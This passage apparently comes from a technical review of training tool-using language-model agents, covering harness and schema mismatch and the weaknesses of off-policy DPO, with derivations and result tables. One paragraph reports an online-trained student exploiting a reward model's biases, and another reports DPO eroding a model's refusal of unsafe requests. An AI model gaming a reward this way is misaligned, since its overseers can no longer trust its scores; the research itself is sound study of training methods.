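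SFT can make an agent rely on tool names. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on map queries and calculations, once with SFT and once with reinforcement learning. When they replaced the tool names with random identifiers, so that only the descriptions showed what each tool did, the SFT model lost more accuracy than the reinforcement learning model. Among the models that Liu and colleagues tested without fine-tuning, meaningless names hurt only the smallest Qwen2.5 model, so the dependence on names may come largely from fine-tuning.

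### Tools and users that behave differently

*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) uses "interface drift" to mean changes to a deployed tool's interface that don't affect its function. A change in function can be harder to notice. In one of Lv and colleagues' tests, a tool that had multiplied its input by 0.5 during training was changed to multiply it by 0.1, and its description was updated to match. The SFT model tended to keep using the old factor. When a tool returned a message that it was obsolete and named a replacement, the SFT model often continued as if the call had succeeded. The model trained by reinforcement learning handled both changes better, but both models did badly when the required order of the tools was reversed. Web pages that change after the trajectories are recorded could cause similar errors, though these tests did not include any.

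Some tools behave differently at deployment because they were simulated during training. Calls to real services can be slow and expensive, so *GTM* (2025) trains a model to write plausible tool results. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) argues that the results needn't be accurate, since an agent can learn to pass the right city and date to a weather tool even if the forecast is invented. It cites ZeroSearch, where agents trained on searches simulated by a 7-billion-parameter model performed about as well as agents trained with real search, and could do better with a 14-billion-parameter simulator.

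This argument is weaker for mistakes. The simulator in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) is instructed to return an error if a call is badly formatted, and to make up reasonable results if a correctly formatted call matches nothing in a reference conversation. A call with a misspelled email address is still correctly formatted, so a simulator like this could invent an order where the shop's database would return an empty list. The refund agent would then get no practice with empty lists, even though it trained on its own rollouts. Testing in the same kind of simulation, as *PhGPO* (2026) does, can't reveal this gap.

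There is less evidence about simulated users. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* uses one 8-billion-parameter model to simulate both the tools and the user. Real customers may be vaguer or wordier than this simulated user. When Lv and colleagues made requests more colloquial, left out details or added irrelevant text, both of their trained models lost accuracy. This shows that the models are sensitive to how users write, but the study didn't compare simulated users with real ones.

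### Prompts and context that change after training

Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, found a mismatch between the system prompts used in training and at deployment. Tang used DPO to train a 9-billion-parameter customer-service agent on pairs drawn from its own runs. The deployment prompt included a planning guide that grouped the tools into phases and gave rules such as looking up a reservation before cancelling it. The first training pairs left this guide out, and DPO lowered the agent's average reward from 0.349 to 0.296. After Tang added the guide to the training prompts, DPO raised the reward from 0.338 to 0.355 over 375 tasks.

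The reversal fits the idea that training and deployment prompts should match, but it doesn't isolate the prompt's effect. Tang also revised the guide between the two versions, attributes part of the improvement to filtering out mislabelled pairs, and chose the best of 16 training settings using the same tasks. Some of the other settings made the agent perform much worse even with the guide.

Even helpful additions to the context work better if the agent has trained with them. Kim and colleagues gave some agents the list of usable tools only at test time. For a 7-billion-parameter model, success was 20.7 points lower than when the model had trained with the list.

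A harness may also shorten long histories by dropping or summarising earlier turns. An agent trained only on full histories would first encounter a summary at deployment. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training on 1.3 billion tokens of trajectories from several harnesses, keeping each harness's own way of condensing context. Internal evaluations showed better generalisation, but the report attributes this to the variety of harness behaviour as a whole, so the effect of the summaries alone is unknown. Context limits can also cause complete failures, as with SERA and Nex-N1, which could not run in Claude Code until Thangarajah and colleagues extended their context length.

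### Ways to reduce the mismatch

The easiest remedy is to explain the new convention in the prompt. Liu and colleagues added one sentence of explanation for each schema. A 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 7 to 52 percent when it had to look up each tool's details before calling it, and from 36 to 64 percent when tools were merged. The explanations helped little with the other schemas.

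Training in the deployment harness removes the mismatch, but a small model may succeed too rarely there to produce enough data for SFT. In *CoTrace*, a 4-billion-parameter model produced only two or three usable trajectories per round, and SFT on them never helped. Reinforcement learning in the same setting increased the number of tasks it solved from 67 to 79 out of 102. If the harness later changes, the model needs more training. Kim and colleagues continued training a 3-billion-parameter model in a new harness for a fifth of the original budget. Its success rate rose from 67.6 to 75.9 percent, 6.2 points below that of a model trained in the new harness from the start.

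Developers can also present the same tasks in several schemas. Liu and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on 2,000 requests, in either the original schema alone or a rotation of seven schemas. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Schema at test time | Untrained | SFT, one schema | SFT, seven | Reinforcement learning, one schema | Reinforcement learning, seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
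| Original | 77 | 79 | 69 | 82 | 81 |
| All tools in a domain merged | 36 | 47 | 70 | 47 | 79 |
| One action spread over several calls | 28 | 18 | 51 | 30 | 62 |
| Tool details looked up first | 7 | 2 | 74 | 13 | 75 |

Training on a mixture of schemas lowered scores on the original schema by eight points with SFT, but by almost nothing with reinforcement learning. In another SFT experiment, the gains carried over to new combinations of familiar changes but not to new kinds of change. On four existing benchmarks with rewritten tools, reinforcement learning on the mixture raised scores by an average of three points for schemas used in training and 0.3 points for the rest.

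Lv and colleagues instead altered 30 percent of the SFT data. They reworded tool names and descriptions to make names a less reliable guide, inserted unexpected tool results followed by a corrective step, and added fatal errors after which the agent should refuse. The first three result columns show the change in accuracy, in points, relative to the unmodified environment. The last shows the percentage of unsolvable tasks the agent refused.

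| Training data | Familiar tool now forbidden | Tool replaced by another | Tool order reversed | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean recordings | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2 |
| With reworded names and descriptions | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1 |
| With unexpected results | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7 |
| With fatal errors | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2 |
| With all three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6 |

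Each alteration mostly repaired the failures closest to it, so developers still have to anticipate what will change.

Training across many harnesses is meant to reduce that burden. The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) recommends randomly varying tools and result formats during training, much as robotics researchers vary their simulators. Results so far are mixed. Nex-N1 was trained on several formats but scored 50.5 percent in OpenHands and only 15.6 percent in mini-swe-agent. *Harness-S* (2026) trains a model to keep, in its main harness, abilities that related harnesses bring out. This transferred better to Claude Code and OpenClaw than reinforcement learning on a fixed mixture of harnesses, but the model still scored lower in those two harnesses than in its main one.

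A mixture can also be dominated by one harness. In *LiteCoder-Terminal*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded trajectories in three harnesses, but 86.6 percent came from Terminus-2. They also benchmarked the trained models in Terminus-2, so the scores don't show whether the other trajectories helped the models work in other harnesses.

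## Why preference pairs written by other models can mislead DPO

DPO computes its loss only on the two responses in each pair. If other models wrote them, the student may rarely produce either one, so training can lower the loss without improving what the student writes. The problem appears even with single responses, where errors don't compound over a trajectory.

### Responses that no pair contains

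Suppose the refund agent has three replies to a customer with a broken kettle. It can search for the order, ask for details the customer has already given, or pay out without searching. The models that wrote the pairs never pay out without searching, so every pair has the search as the chosen reply and the question as the rejected one. The table gives invented probabilities for the student's replies, along with the DPO loss with $\beta = 0.1$.

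| | Search (chosen) | Ask again (rejected) | Pay without searching (in no pair) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Partway through | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Good result | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Bad result | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.45 |

The search is 16 times as likely as the question in both the good and bad results, so their loss is the same and the pairs don't favour either result.

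The middle two rows come from a simple model in which each reply has its own adjustable weight, and its probability is that weight divided by the total. DPO multiplies the chosen reply's weight by some factor, divides the rejected reply's weight by the same factor and leaves the third unchanged. Partway through training, the factor is 4, so the weights are 0.20 for the search, 0.20 for the question and 0.15 for paying without searching. The question's weight has fallen by 0.60 and the search's has risen by only 0.15, so the total is smaller and paying without searching has a larger share of it. In this model, that share rises only if the student starts out writing the chosen reply less often than the rejected one, which is likely when a teacher wrote the chosen replies and the student wrote the rejected ones. More training then reverses the rise. A real language model has no separate weight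 for each reply, so it could still end up paying without searching more often.

If the student had written the pairs itself, about a quarter of them would have contained one reply that paid without searching and one that did not, and a judge could have rejected the first.

Theorists call this property coverage. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, define global coverage as the existence of a constant $C$ such that

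$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} \le C$$

for every policy $\pi$, task $x$ and response $y$, where $\mu$ is the distribution that the recorded responses came from. Any response that some policy might produce must therefore have at least a minimum chance of appearing in the data. They proved that DPO needs this condition to be sure of reaching the best policy. Online reinforcement learning, which trains a reward model on the same pairs and then scores the student's own samples, needs coverage only of policies close to the reference model.

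The difference arises because online training measures the student's drift from the reference model on the student's current responses, while DPO measures it only on the recorded ones. Song and colleagues therefore propose HyPO, which keeps the DPO loss on recorded pairs and adds a reverse-KL penalty computed on fresh samples from the student. HyPO outperformed DPO on summarisation and chat. The samples need no labels, but the student has to generate them throughout training.

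Even preference pairs that cover every possible output may mislead DPO. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three outputs and unlimited comparisons, in which DPO learns the right preference, the opposite one or nothing at all, depending on how often each pair of outputs appears. When a student model can't represent the true preferences exactly, DPO can only fit them approximately, and that fit depends mostly on the most frequent comparisons.

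Chosen responses that the student would rarely write also stop affecting training early. The log-ratio starts at zero however rare the response is, so *P²-DPO* (2026) overstates the problem when it argues that these responses give almost no signal at all because dividing by the reference model's tiny probability makes the log-ratio enormous. But the signal can fade quickly once training begins. Suppose the student gives a 300-token response an average log-probability of −1.7 per token. Raising that to −1.6 adds 30 to the total, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the sigmoid factor that weights the pair's update falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The pair then has little further effect on training, even though the student is still very unlikely to write the response.

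### When the chosen response loses probability too

The DPO loss depends on the two responses only through the difference $h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)$. If the log-probability of the chosen response falls by 1 and that of the rejected response falls by 4, the loss improves as much as if the chosen response had risen by 1 and the rejected response had fallen by 2.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses even as training lowers the loss. It calls the displacement benign if the probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

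DPO can make the preferred answer less likely, even with a single prompt and one-word answers. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to as low as 0.39, and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" were among the words that became more likely. Training models to prefer "No" to "Never" often made "Yes" much more likely.

This can't happen if every response has its own weight, as in the refund example, because the chosen response always gains. A language model instead computes each word's score from vectors, and the update moves in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. If the two words are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what they share, including much of their meaning, and the remaining direction may favour an unrelated or opposite word.

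Whole responses can interfere in the same way. Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. They used the model's internal representations to score how similar the two responses in each pair were. Removing the pairs with the most similar responses prevented the drop more effectively than adding an SFT loss on the chosen responses.

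Public preference data contain many such pairs. In UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, GPT-4 chose between responses from different language models. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a pair from it whose chosen and rejected responses were both "Female." The paper also calculated that, for 71 percent of the test pairs, an update to a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B that made the rejected response less likely would also make the chosen one less likely.

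But displacement can also happen with pairs that the student wrote itself, which the analysis by Razin and colleagues also covers. These may well be more alike than pairs from two different authors. Displacement isn't always harmful. Song and colleagues point out that if both recorded responses are mediocre, a good student should write both less often, and shared weights can help it move towards better responses that no pair contains.

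### Changing the loss

Several groups attribute displacement to the way the loss treats rejected responses. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, note that the loss approaches its minimum as the probability of the rejected response goes to zero, almost regardless of what happens to the chosen one. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the relative sensitivity of the loss to the two probabilities:

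$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right| \Big/ \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right| = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}$$

When the chosen response is 16 times as likely as the rejected one, a small change in the rejected response's probability affects the loss 16 times as much as an equal change in the chosen response's probability. In simulations, Ma and colleagues found that DPO behaved much like standard reinforcement learning from human feedback when the data matched the model's own outputs, but not when the data differed from them.

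However, this imbalance depends on the units. The loss has equally large gradients for both responses when measured with respect to their log-probabilities. So the imbalance alone doesn't explain why chosen responses lose probability, and the similarity between the two responses must also contribute.

Cho and colleagues observed the effect by training a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1 percent of UltraFeedback for 100 passes, far more repetition than is usual. Both responses lost probability, so responses outside the pairs gained it. They then compared three remedies:

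- An added SFT loss directly raises the probability of the chosen response. At common settings, it pulls on that response at least ten times as hard as DPO does. In the same repeated training, it pushed the chosen responses towards certainty and moved the student far from the reference model.
- DPOP adds a penalty when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. In a small simulation, this prevented a fall but did little to raise the probability.
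- BDPO, their own method, replaces the student's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of the student's and the reference model's. Pushing the rejected response towards zero then has a limited payoff.

With an equal mixture, the good result in the refund example has a BDPO loss of 0.54 and the bad result 0.72, so the loss now separates them. BDPO also guarantees that the chosen response keeps at least half its original probability, as long as every update lowers the loss. For a response that started at 5 percent, this guarantees only 2.5 percent.

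The next table gives scores in percent on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with SFT loss | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPOP | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| BDPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

BDPO scored highest in every column. But each score comes from a single training run, and IFEval has only 541 prompts, so differences of one or two points could be noise.

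DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor $f$ just below 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w) - f\,h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

A smaller $f$ leaves the chosen response more likely, but the student ranks fewer test pairs correctly. On MT-Bench, where a judge model scores conversations out of 10, Llama 3 8B scored 6.51 with ordinary DPO, 6.74 with $f = 0.9$ and 6.12 with $f = 0.5$. No constant $f$ beat DPO for Qwen 2 7B, though gradually raising it from 0.95 to 1 increased the score from 6.88 to 7.04. Yang and colleagues tried many settings, so the best ones may look better than they are. With $f = 1.05$, the model soon produced unreadable text.

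These remedies can keep the chosen response from losing probability, but they don't add information about responses missing from the pairs.

### Style as a shortcut

If a teacher wrote every chosen response and the student every rejected one, the student can lower the loss by learning to recognise which model wrote each response. Suppose the teacher always begins with "I can help with that" and the student with "Sure". Raising the log-probability of the teacher's opening by 3 and lowering the student's by 3 reduces the loss on every pair from 0.69 to 0.44. The refund agent would sound like its teacher but might still pay the wrong customer. Xiao and colleagues list length and style among the shortcuts that models trained with DPO are known to exploit.

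*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment that varied the source of both the chosen and the rejected responses. For each problem in the MATH dataset, a 33-billion-parameter Baichuan2 model wrote eight answers, and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst. The researchers either kept these pairs or replaced the chosen answer with the dataset's own solution, the rejected answer with one from an older Qwen model, or both. They trained the 33B model and a 13B version on each of the four resulting sets of pairs. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4 gave full marks on held-out MATH problems and on SuperCLUE-Math, a test set from a different source.

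| Chosen from | Rejected from | 13B, MATH | 13B, SuperCLUE | 33B, MATH | 33B, SuperCLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | | 6.0 | 46.3 | 25.7 | 79.5 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | 7.9 | 52.8 | 29.9 | 80.2 |
| Dataset | Baichuan2-33B | 4.8 | 47.9 | 29.2 | 72.2 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Qwen | 4.3 | 41.2 | 28.2 | 74.8 |
| Dataset | Qwen | 3.2 | 39.5 | 28.6 | 80.2 |

Pairs written entirely by the 33B model gave the best or joint best result in every column. Yan and colleagues conclude that mixing in off-policy data weakens DPO, and warn against the common practice of pairing a dataset's correct solution with the student's own wrong answer. When trained on such pairs, the 33B model did almost as well on MATH as with any others, but scored seven points lower on SuperCLUE.

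The evidence is less clear for the larger model than this conclusion suggests. All four versions beat the untrained 33B model on MATH, but the differences among them are within sampling noise for 2,000 test problems. On SuperCLUE, the version trained without student-written answers did as well as the one trained only on them.

The results also don't show that style was the cause, because the dataset's solutions and the Qwen answers differ from the student's in correctness, length and familiarity too. A cleaner test would pair good and bad answers from the same outside model.

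Displacement, in which the chosen answers lose probability during training, doesn't explain the pattern either. It happened only when the 33B model had written both answers, and that combination worked best. The rejected answers lost probability in all four cases, but least in that one. Yan and colleagues think this slower fall made training more stable.

As a remedy, they weight the rejected response less than the chosen one. At their setting for mathematics, this is equivalent to DPO-Shift with $f = 0.8$. It raised the 33B model's MATH score only from 29.9 to 30.1.

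### Offline, periodically refreshed and online pairs

Response pairs that the student wrote before training become outdated as the student changes. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters by varying how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated new responses. For mathematics, software checked the answers and paired a correct one with an incorrect one. For chat, a reward model picked the best and worst responses. The last column gives the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares each response with one from another model. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning from outcomes.

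| Training | New responses | Math500, % | AlpacaEval, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.4 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7 | 39.4 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 100 updates | 58.9 | Not reported |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 updates | 57.2 | 61.1 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 5 updates | Not tested | 58.5 |
| Online DPO | Every update | 58.7 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | Every update | 58.1 | 59.1 |

Offline DPO captured only about half of online DPO's gain on mathematics and a quarter of its gain on chat. Refreshing the responses every 10 updates worked nearly as well as refreshing them at every update. Refreshing every 100 updates was enough for mathematics but too unstable for chat. Less frequent refreshing saves time because the system can generate a large batch of responses in parallel.

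The same student wrote all these responses, so the experiment measures the effect of outdated pairs, not pairs written by other models. The chat gains may also be somewhat inflated, because the students learned to write longer responses, which the reward model favoured. Fresh pairs also don't protect skills that the training prompts leave out. After online DPO on chat prompts alone, the model's Math500 score fell from 47.4 to 35.0 percent.

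Adding an SFT loss on the chosen responses did not help here. Lanchantin and colleagues think this is because the chosen responses had not lost much probability without it.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why fresh pairs work better. Each round of DPO makes good responses more common in the student's output, so the next round of pairs contains more useful comparisons. In a simplified setting where a first batch needs about $C$ comparisons, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $C \log(1/\varepsilon)$ comparisons with fresh pairs. With pairs from the initial student alone, any method may need about $C/\varepsilon^2$. At that rate, making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as much data, while with fresh pairs it takes only a fixed number of extra comparisons. The result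 assumes that the student can represent the ideal policy, that the judge is consistent and that each batch is large enough.

In one chat experiment, three rounds of on-policy DPO raised a Llama 3 8B model's AlpacaEval win rate from 32.0 percent to 39.8, 43.2 and then 45.4 percent. Three passes over a fixed dataset reached 41.3 percent.

Earlier studies reached similar conclusions. According to Song and colleagues, Yunhao Tang and co-authors (2024) tested several explanations for the advantage of online methods and concluded that on-policy sampling was necessary. Tajwar and co-authors (2024) found that fresh samples and losses that lower the probability of bad responses each helped, and recommended using both.

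*CroCo* (2026) reports an exception on a set of Danish language tasks, where offline DPO improved a 9-billion-parameter model by about 0.6 points, while online DPO left it within 0.2 points of its starting score. *CroCo* attributes this to the separate reward model that ranked the responses. An online student keeps generating new responses that exploit the reward model's biases, whereas an offline student trains only on a fixed set of its rankings. The gain is small and may not generalise, but the explanation is plausible, because the quality of fresh pairs depends on the reward model that ranks them.

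### When the other model's responses are better

A student trained only on pairs of its own responses can't learn a response it never writes. In their mathematics experiments, Lanchantin and colleagues had to skip a problem whenever the student's answers were all right or all wrong, which happened about half the time. When they are all wrong, a correct answer from another model would at least provide a preferred response for the pair.

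Kim and colleagues proved a lower bound for fixed data that depends on the coverage of the model that wrote the responses. In theory, a teacher that often writes good responses can therefore provide more informative pairs than a weak student can. Kim and colleagues also designed a way to choose comparisons in advance that needs only two rounds of data collection in their simplified setting.

Pairs from other models help in practice. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, DPO on UltraFeedback raised Llama 3 8B's MT-Bench score from 5.64 to 6.51. The 33B Baichuan2 model also improved on MATH, from 25.7 to 29.2 percent, when the chosen answers were the dataset's solutions and the rejected answers were the model's own.

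The 13B Baichuan2 model may be the most useful case. Yan and colleagues describe its best combination as on-policy, but its 33B sibling wrote those answers because the 13B model couldn't produce enough good ones. The 13B model gave them an average log-probability of −0.92 per token, compared with about −1.7 for the dataset's solutions and the Qwen answers. It therefore learned from a stronger model whose writing was fairly familiar. The 33B model had also written both answers in each pair, so the 13B model couldn't use authorship to distinguish the preferred answer from the rejected one. The 13B model's SuperCLUE score rose by 6.5 points.

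These experiments suggest that another model's responses are most useful when the student already assigns them fairly high probability and when that other model also wrote the rejected responses. However, none of the experiments looked only at problems the student can't solve, where another model's responses should help most.

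## Applying DPO to multi-step tool use

Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO for single responses, in which the model writes every word. An agent's trajectory also contains tool outputs, and two attempts at the same task usually reach different states once their steps differ. Developers therefore have to decide which parts of a trajectory the loss should cover, and whether to compare whole trajectories or single steps.

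### A DPO loss for whole trajectories

The obvious approach treats a trajectory as one long response. The probabilities of the tool results are the same for the student and the reference model, so they cancel and leave only the agent's steps in the log-ratio:

$$H_\theta(\tau) = \log \frac{P_\theta(\tau)}{P_{\text{ref}}(\tau)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

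With $\tau_w$ as the chosen trajectory and $\tau_l$ as the rejected one, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,H_\theta(\tau_w) - H_\theta(\tau_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

This formula is only valid under a condition, which Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, found by deriving the loss backwards from the last step. Let $R(\tau)$ be the reward for the whole attempt, let $Q(s_t, a_t)$ be the value of taking step $a_t$ and acting optimally afterwards, and let $V(s_t)$ be the value of the state before the agent chooses. The agent's objective is the same as in ordinary DPO. Then

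$$Q(s_T, a_T) = R(\tau), \qquad Q(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}_{o_t}\big[V(s_{t+1})\big] \;\text{ for } t < T, \qquad V(s_t) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{Q(s_t,a)/\beta}\big]$$

The best policy $\pi^*$ satisfies $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) = Q - V$ at every step. Adding this up over the trajectory gives

$$R(\tau) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + V(s_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \Big( V(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}_{o_t}\big[V(s_{t+1})\big] \Big)$$

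Both trajectories start from the same task, so $V(s_1)$ cancels when DPO compares them. The last sum measures luck, or how much better each tool result was than the agent could have expected. If the history determines every tool result, this sum is zero and the simple loss is correct. A Python interpreter mostly meets this condition because the same code returns the same output, but a real or simulated customer doesn't.

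Luck can lead DPO to prefer an action that scores worse on average. Suppose, with invented scores, that the refund agent can ask for a photo of the broken kettle, which always earns 0.6, or offer store credit, which earns 1 if the customer accepts and 0 otherwise. If 55 percent of customers accept, the offer averages only 0.55 but wins 55 percent of comparisons with the photo request. DPO would learn to prefer the offer, and more pairs wouldn't change that. This reversal can't happen if every attempt either passes or fails, because the option that succeeds more often then also wins more comparisons. Correcting for luck requires a second model that estimates $V$, and Xiong and colleagues note that the method then starts to resemble ordinary reinforcement learning.

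They tested the simple loss on mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, where the condition holds. Each model attempted every problem 30 times, software paired a correct attempt with an incorrect one, and training ran for three rounds. The table gives percent accuracy on MATH.

| Model | SFT | DPO, tool results included in the loss | DPO, agent's steps only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 46.1 | 48.9 | 51.2 |
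| CodeGemma 1.1 7B | 46.4 | 48.9 | 50.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.7 | 45.1 | 47.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51.0 | 53.1 | 54.5 |

Leaving the tool results out of the loss helped all four models, as the derivation predicts and as Singhal and colleagues found for SFT. Xiong and colleagues think that models trained with the results in the loss were learning to predict the interpreter's output, including the long error messages that bad code produces.

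### ETO: pairing the student's failures with the teacher's successes

Both trajectories in those pairs came from the student. An earlier recipe, which Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, called ETO (exploration-based trajectory optimization), uses recordings from a teacher as well:

1. SFT trains the student on the teacher's trajectories.
2. The student attempts each training task once.
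3. Software compares the student's final score with the teacher's on the same task. The higher-scoring trajectory, usually the teacher's, becomes the chosen one. Ties produce no pair.
4. DPO trains the student on these pairs, with the student from the start of the round as the reference model.
5. The updated student attempts the same tasks again, and the cycle repeats.

The next table shows average scores out of 100 for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. "New" test tasks are variations missing from the training data, such as boiling lead when the training tasks only involved boiling water.

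| Training | WebShop | ScienceWorld | ScienceWorld, new | ALFWorld | ALFWorld, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| SFT, adding the student's own successes | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| PPO, a reinforcement-learning method | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

ETO did best on every benchmark, and the second row suggests that the failures helped in a way that extra successes did not. But on WebShop and ScienceWorld, scores rose for only two rounds and began to fall after the third. On ALFWorld, only the first round helped, and later rounds left the student worse than SFT had. Song and colleagues attribute the declines to overfitting, because every round reuses the same tasks and teacher trajectories.

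In the usual pair, only the rejected trajectory is on-policy, because the student produced its steps and states while the teacher produced those of the chosen trajectory. The two trajectories share only the initial request.

In a failed run, the refund student might misspell the address, get an empty list, make up an order number and pay the wrong customer. The preferred run in the pair is the teacher's, which finds the order and refunds it correctly. DPO makes the student less likely to invent an order number after an empty list, which SFT on the teacher's recordings can't do directly. But no chosen step starts from an empty list, so the pair doesn't show what to do instead. The lost probability could go to another bad reply, as it can to any response the pairs don't cover.

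DPO also lowers the probability of everything else in the failed run, including any sensible steps. Song and colleagues acknowledge that ETO treats a failed run as if it had been wrong from the first step, although many runs go wrong only in the middle.

DPO helped only after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had taught the model to do the task to some extent. On WebShop, without a teacher, training the untrained student on pairs of its own better and worse attempts lowered its score from 17.9 to 12.5. SFT on its own successful attempts raised the score from 17.9 to 48.4, and adding ETO after that raised it to 51.2.

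### DMPO: a constraint on visited states

DMPO (direct multi-turn preference optimization) keeps trajectory pairs but changes the penalty that holds the student to the reference model. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, wanted it to cover the states that the agent reaches as well as its choices in them. They therefore defined it on the state-action occupancy measure, which describes how often a policy reaches state $s$ and takes step $a$ there:

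$$d^\pi(s,a) = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma^T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1}\, P(s_t = s,\, a_t = a \mid \pi)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The agent now maximises its average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $d^{\pi}$ and $d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$. The solution has the familiar form

$$d^{\pi^*}(s,a) = \frac{1}{Z}\, d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)\, e^{r(s,a)/\beta}$$

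where $r(s,a)$ is the reward for a single step and $Z$ is one constant for all states. Solving for the reward puts a $\log Z$ into every step. A 10-step trajectory and a 20-step trajectory would therefore contain different amounts of it, and it would not cancel. Dividing each trajectory's discounted reward by the sum of its discount weights leaves exactly one $\log Z$ on each side. This is DMPO's length normalization.

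The environment's probabilities cancel as before. Reaching step $t$ depends on all the steps before it, so the log-ratio of $d^{\pi_\theta}$ to $d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ at step $t$ is the sum of the policy log-ratios from step 1 to step $t$. The first step's log-ratio therefore appears in every term, and the last step's in only one. Collecting the terms gives the trajectory loss from before, with a weight on each step:

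$$\phi(t,T) = \frac{\gamma^{\,t-1}\,(1-\gamma^{\,T-t+1})}{1-\gamma^{T}}$$

The first step always has weight 1. In a ten-step trajectory with $\gamma = 0.9$, the fifth step has weight 0.47 and the last 0.06. With $\gamma = 0.5$, those weights fall to 0.06 and 0.001, so the loss hardly depends on how the run ended. At $\gamma = 0$ only the first step counts. The normalization doesn't remove every effect of length, because with $\gamma$ close to 1 the total weight still grows with the number of steps.

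Shi and colleagues argue that a constraint on visited states pulls the agent back towards familiar states after a mistake. This argument is weak for language agents, because a mistake stays in their history. Shi and colleagues concede that an agent can't reach a late state more often than the earlier states that lead to it, so the ideal occupancy measure in the formula may be unattainable, in which case the loss is only an approximation. Xiong and colleagues' derivation shows that normalising constants cancel over several turns under the ordinary constraint when the history determines the tool results, although Shi and colleagues say they can't.

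In practice, DMPO reweights the steps in the same pairs that plain DPO uses. When the rejected trajectories included runs full of repeated actions or meaningless words, DMPO beat plain DPO in eight of ten comparisons, mostly by one or two points out of 100, but lost by four points on familiar ALFWorld tasks with Llama 2. Its advantage was clearest with long rejected trajectories, because plain DPO's performance fell quickly as they got longer and DMPO's did not. Small values of $\gamma$ worked best when the repetitive or meaningless runs were included, since these tend to degenerate late, and larger values worked best after they were filtered out.

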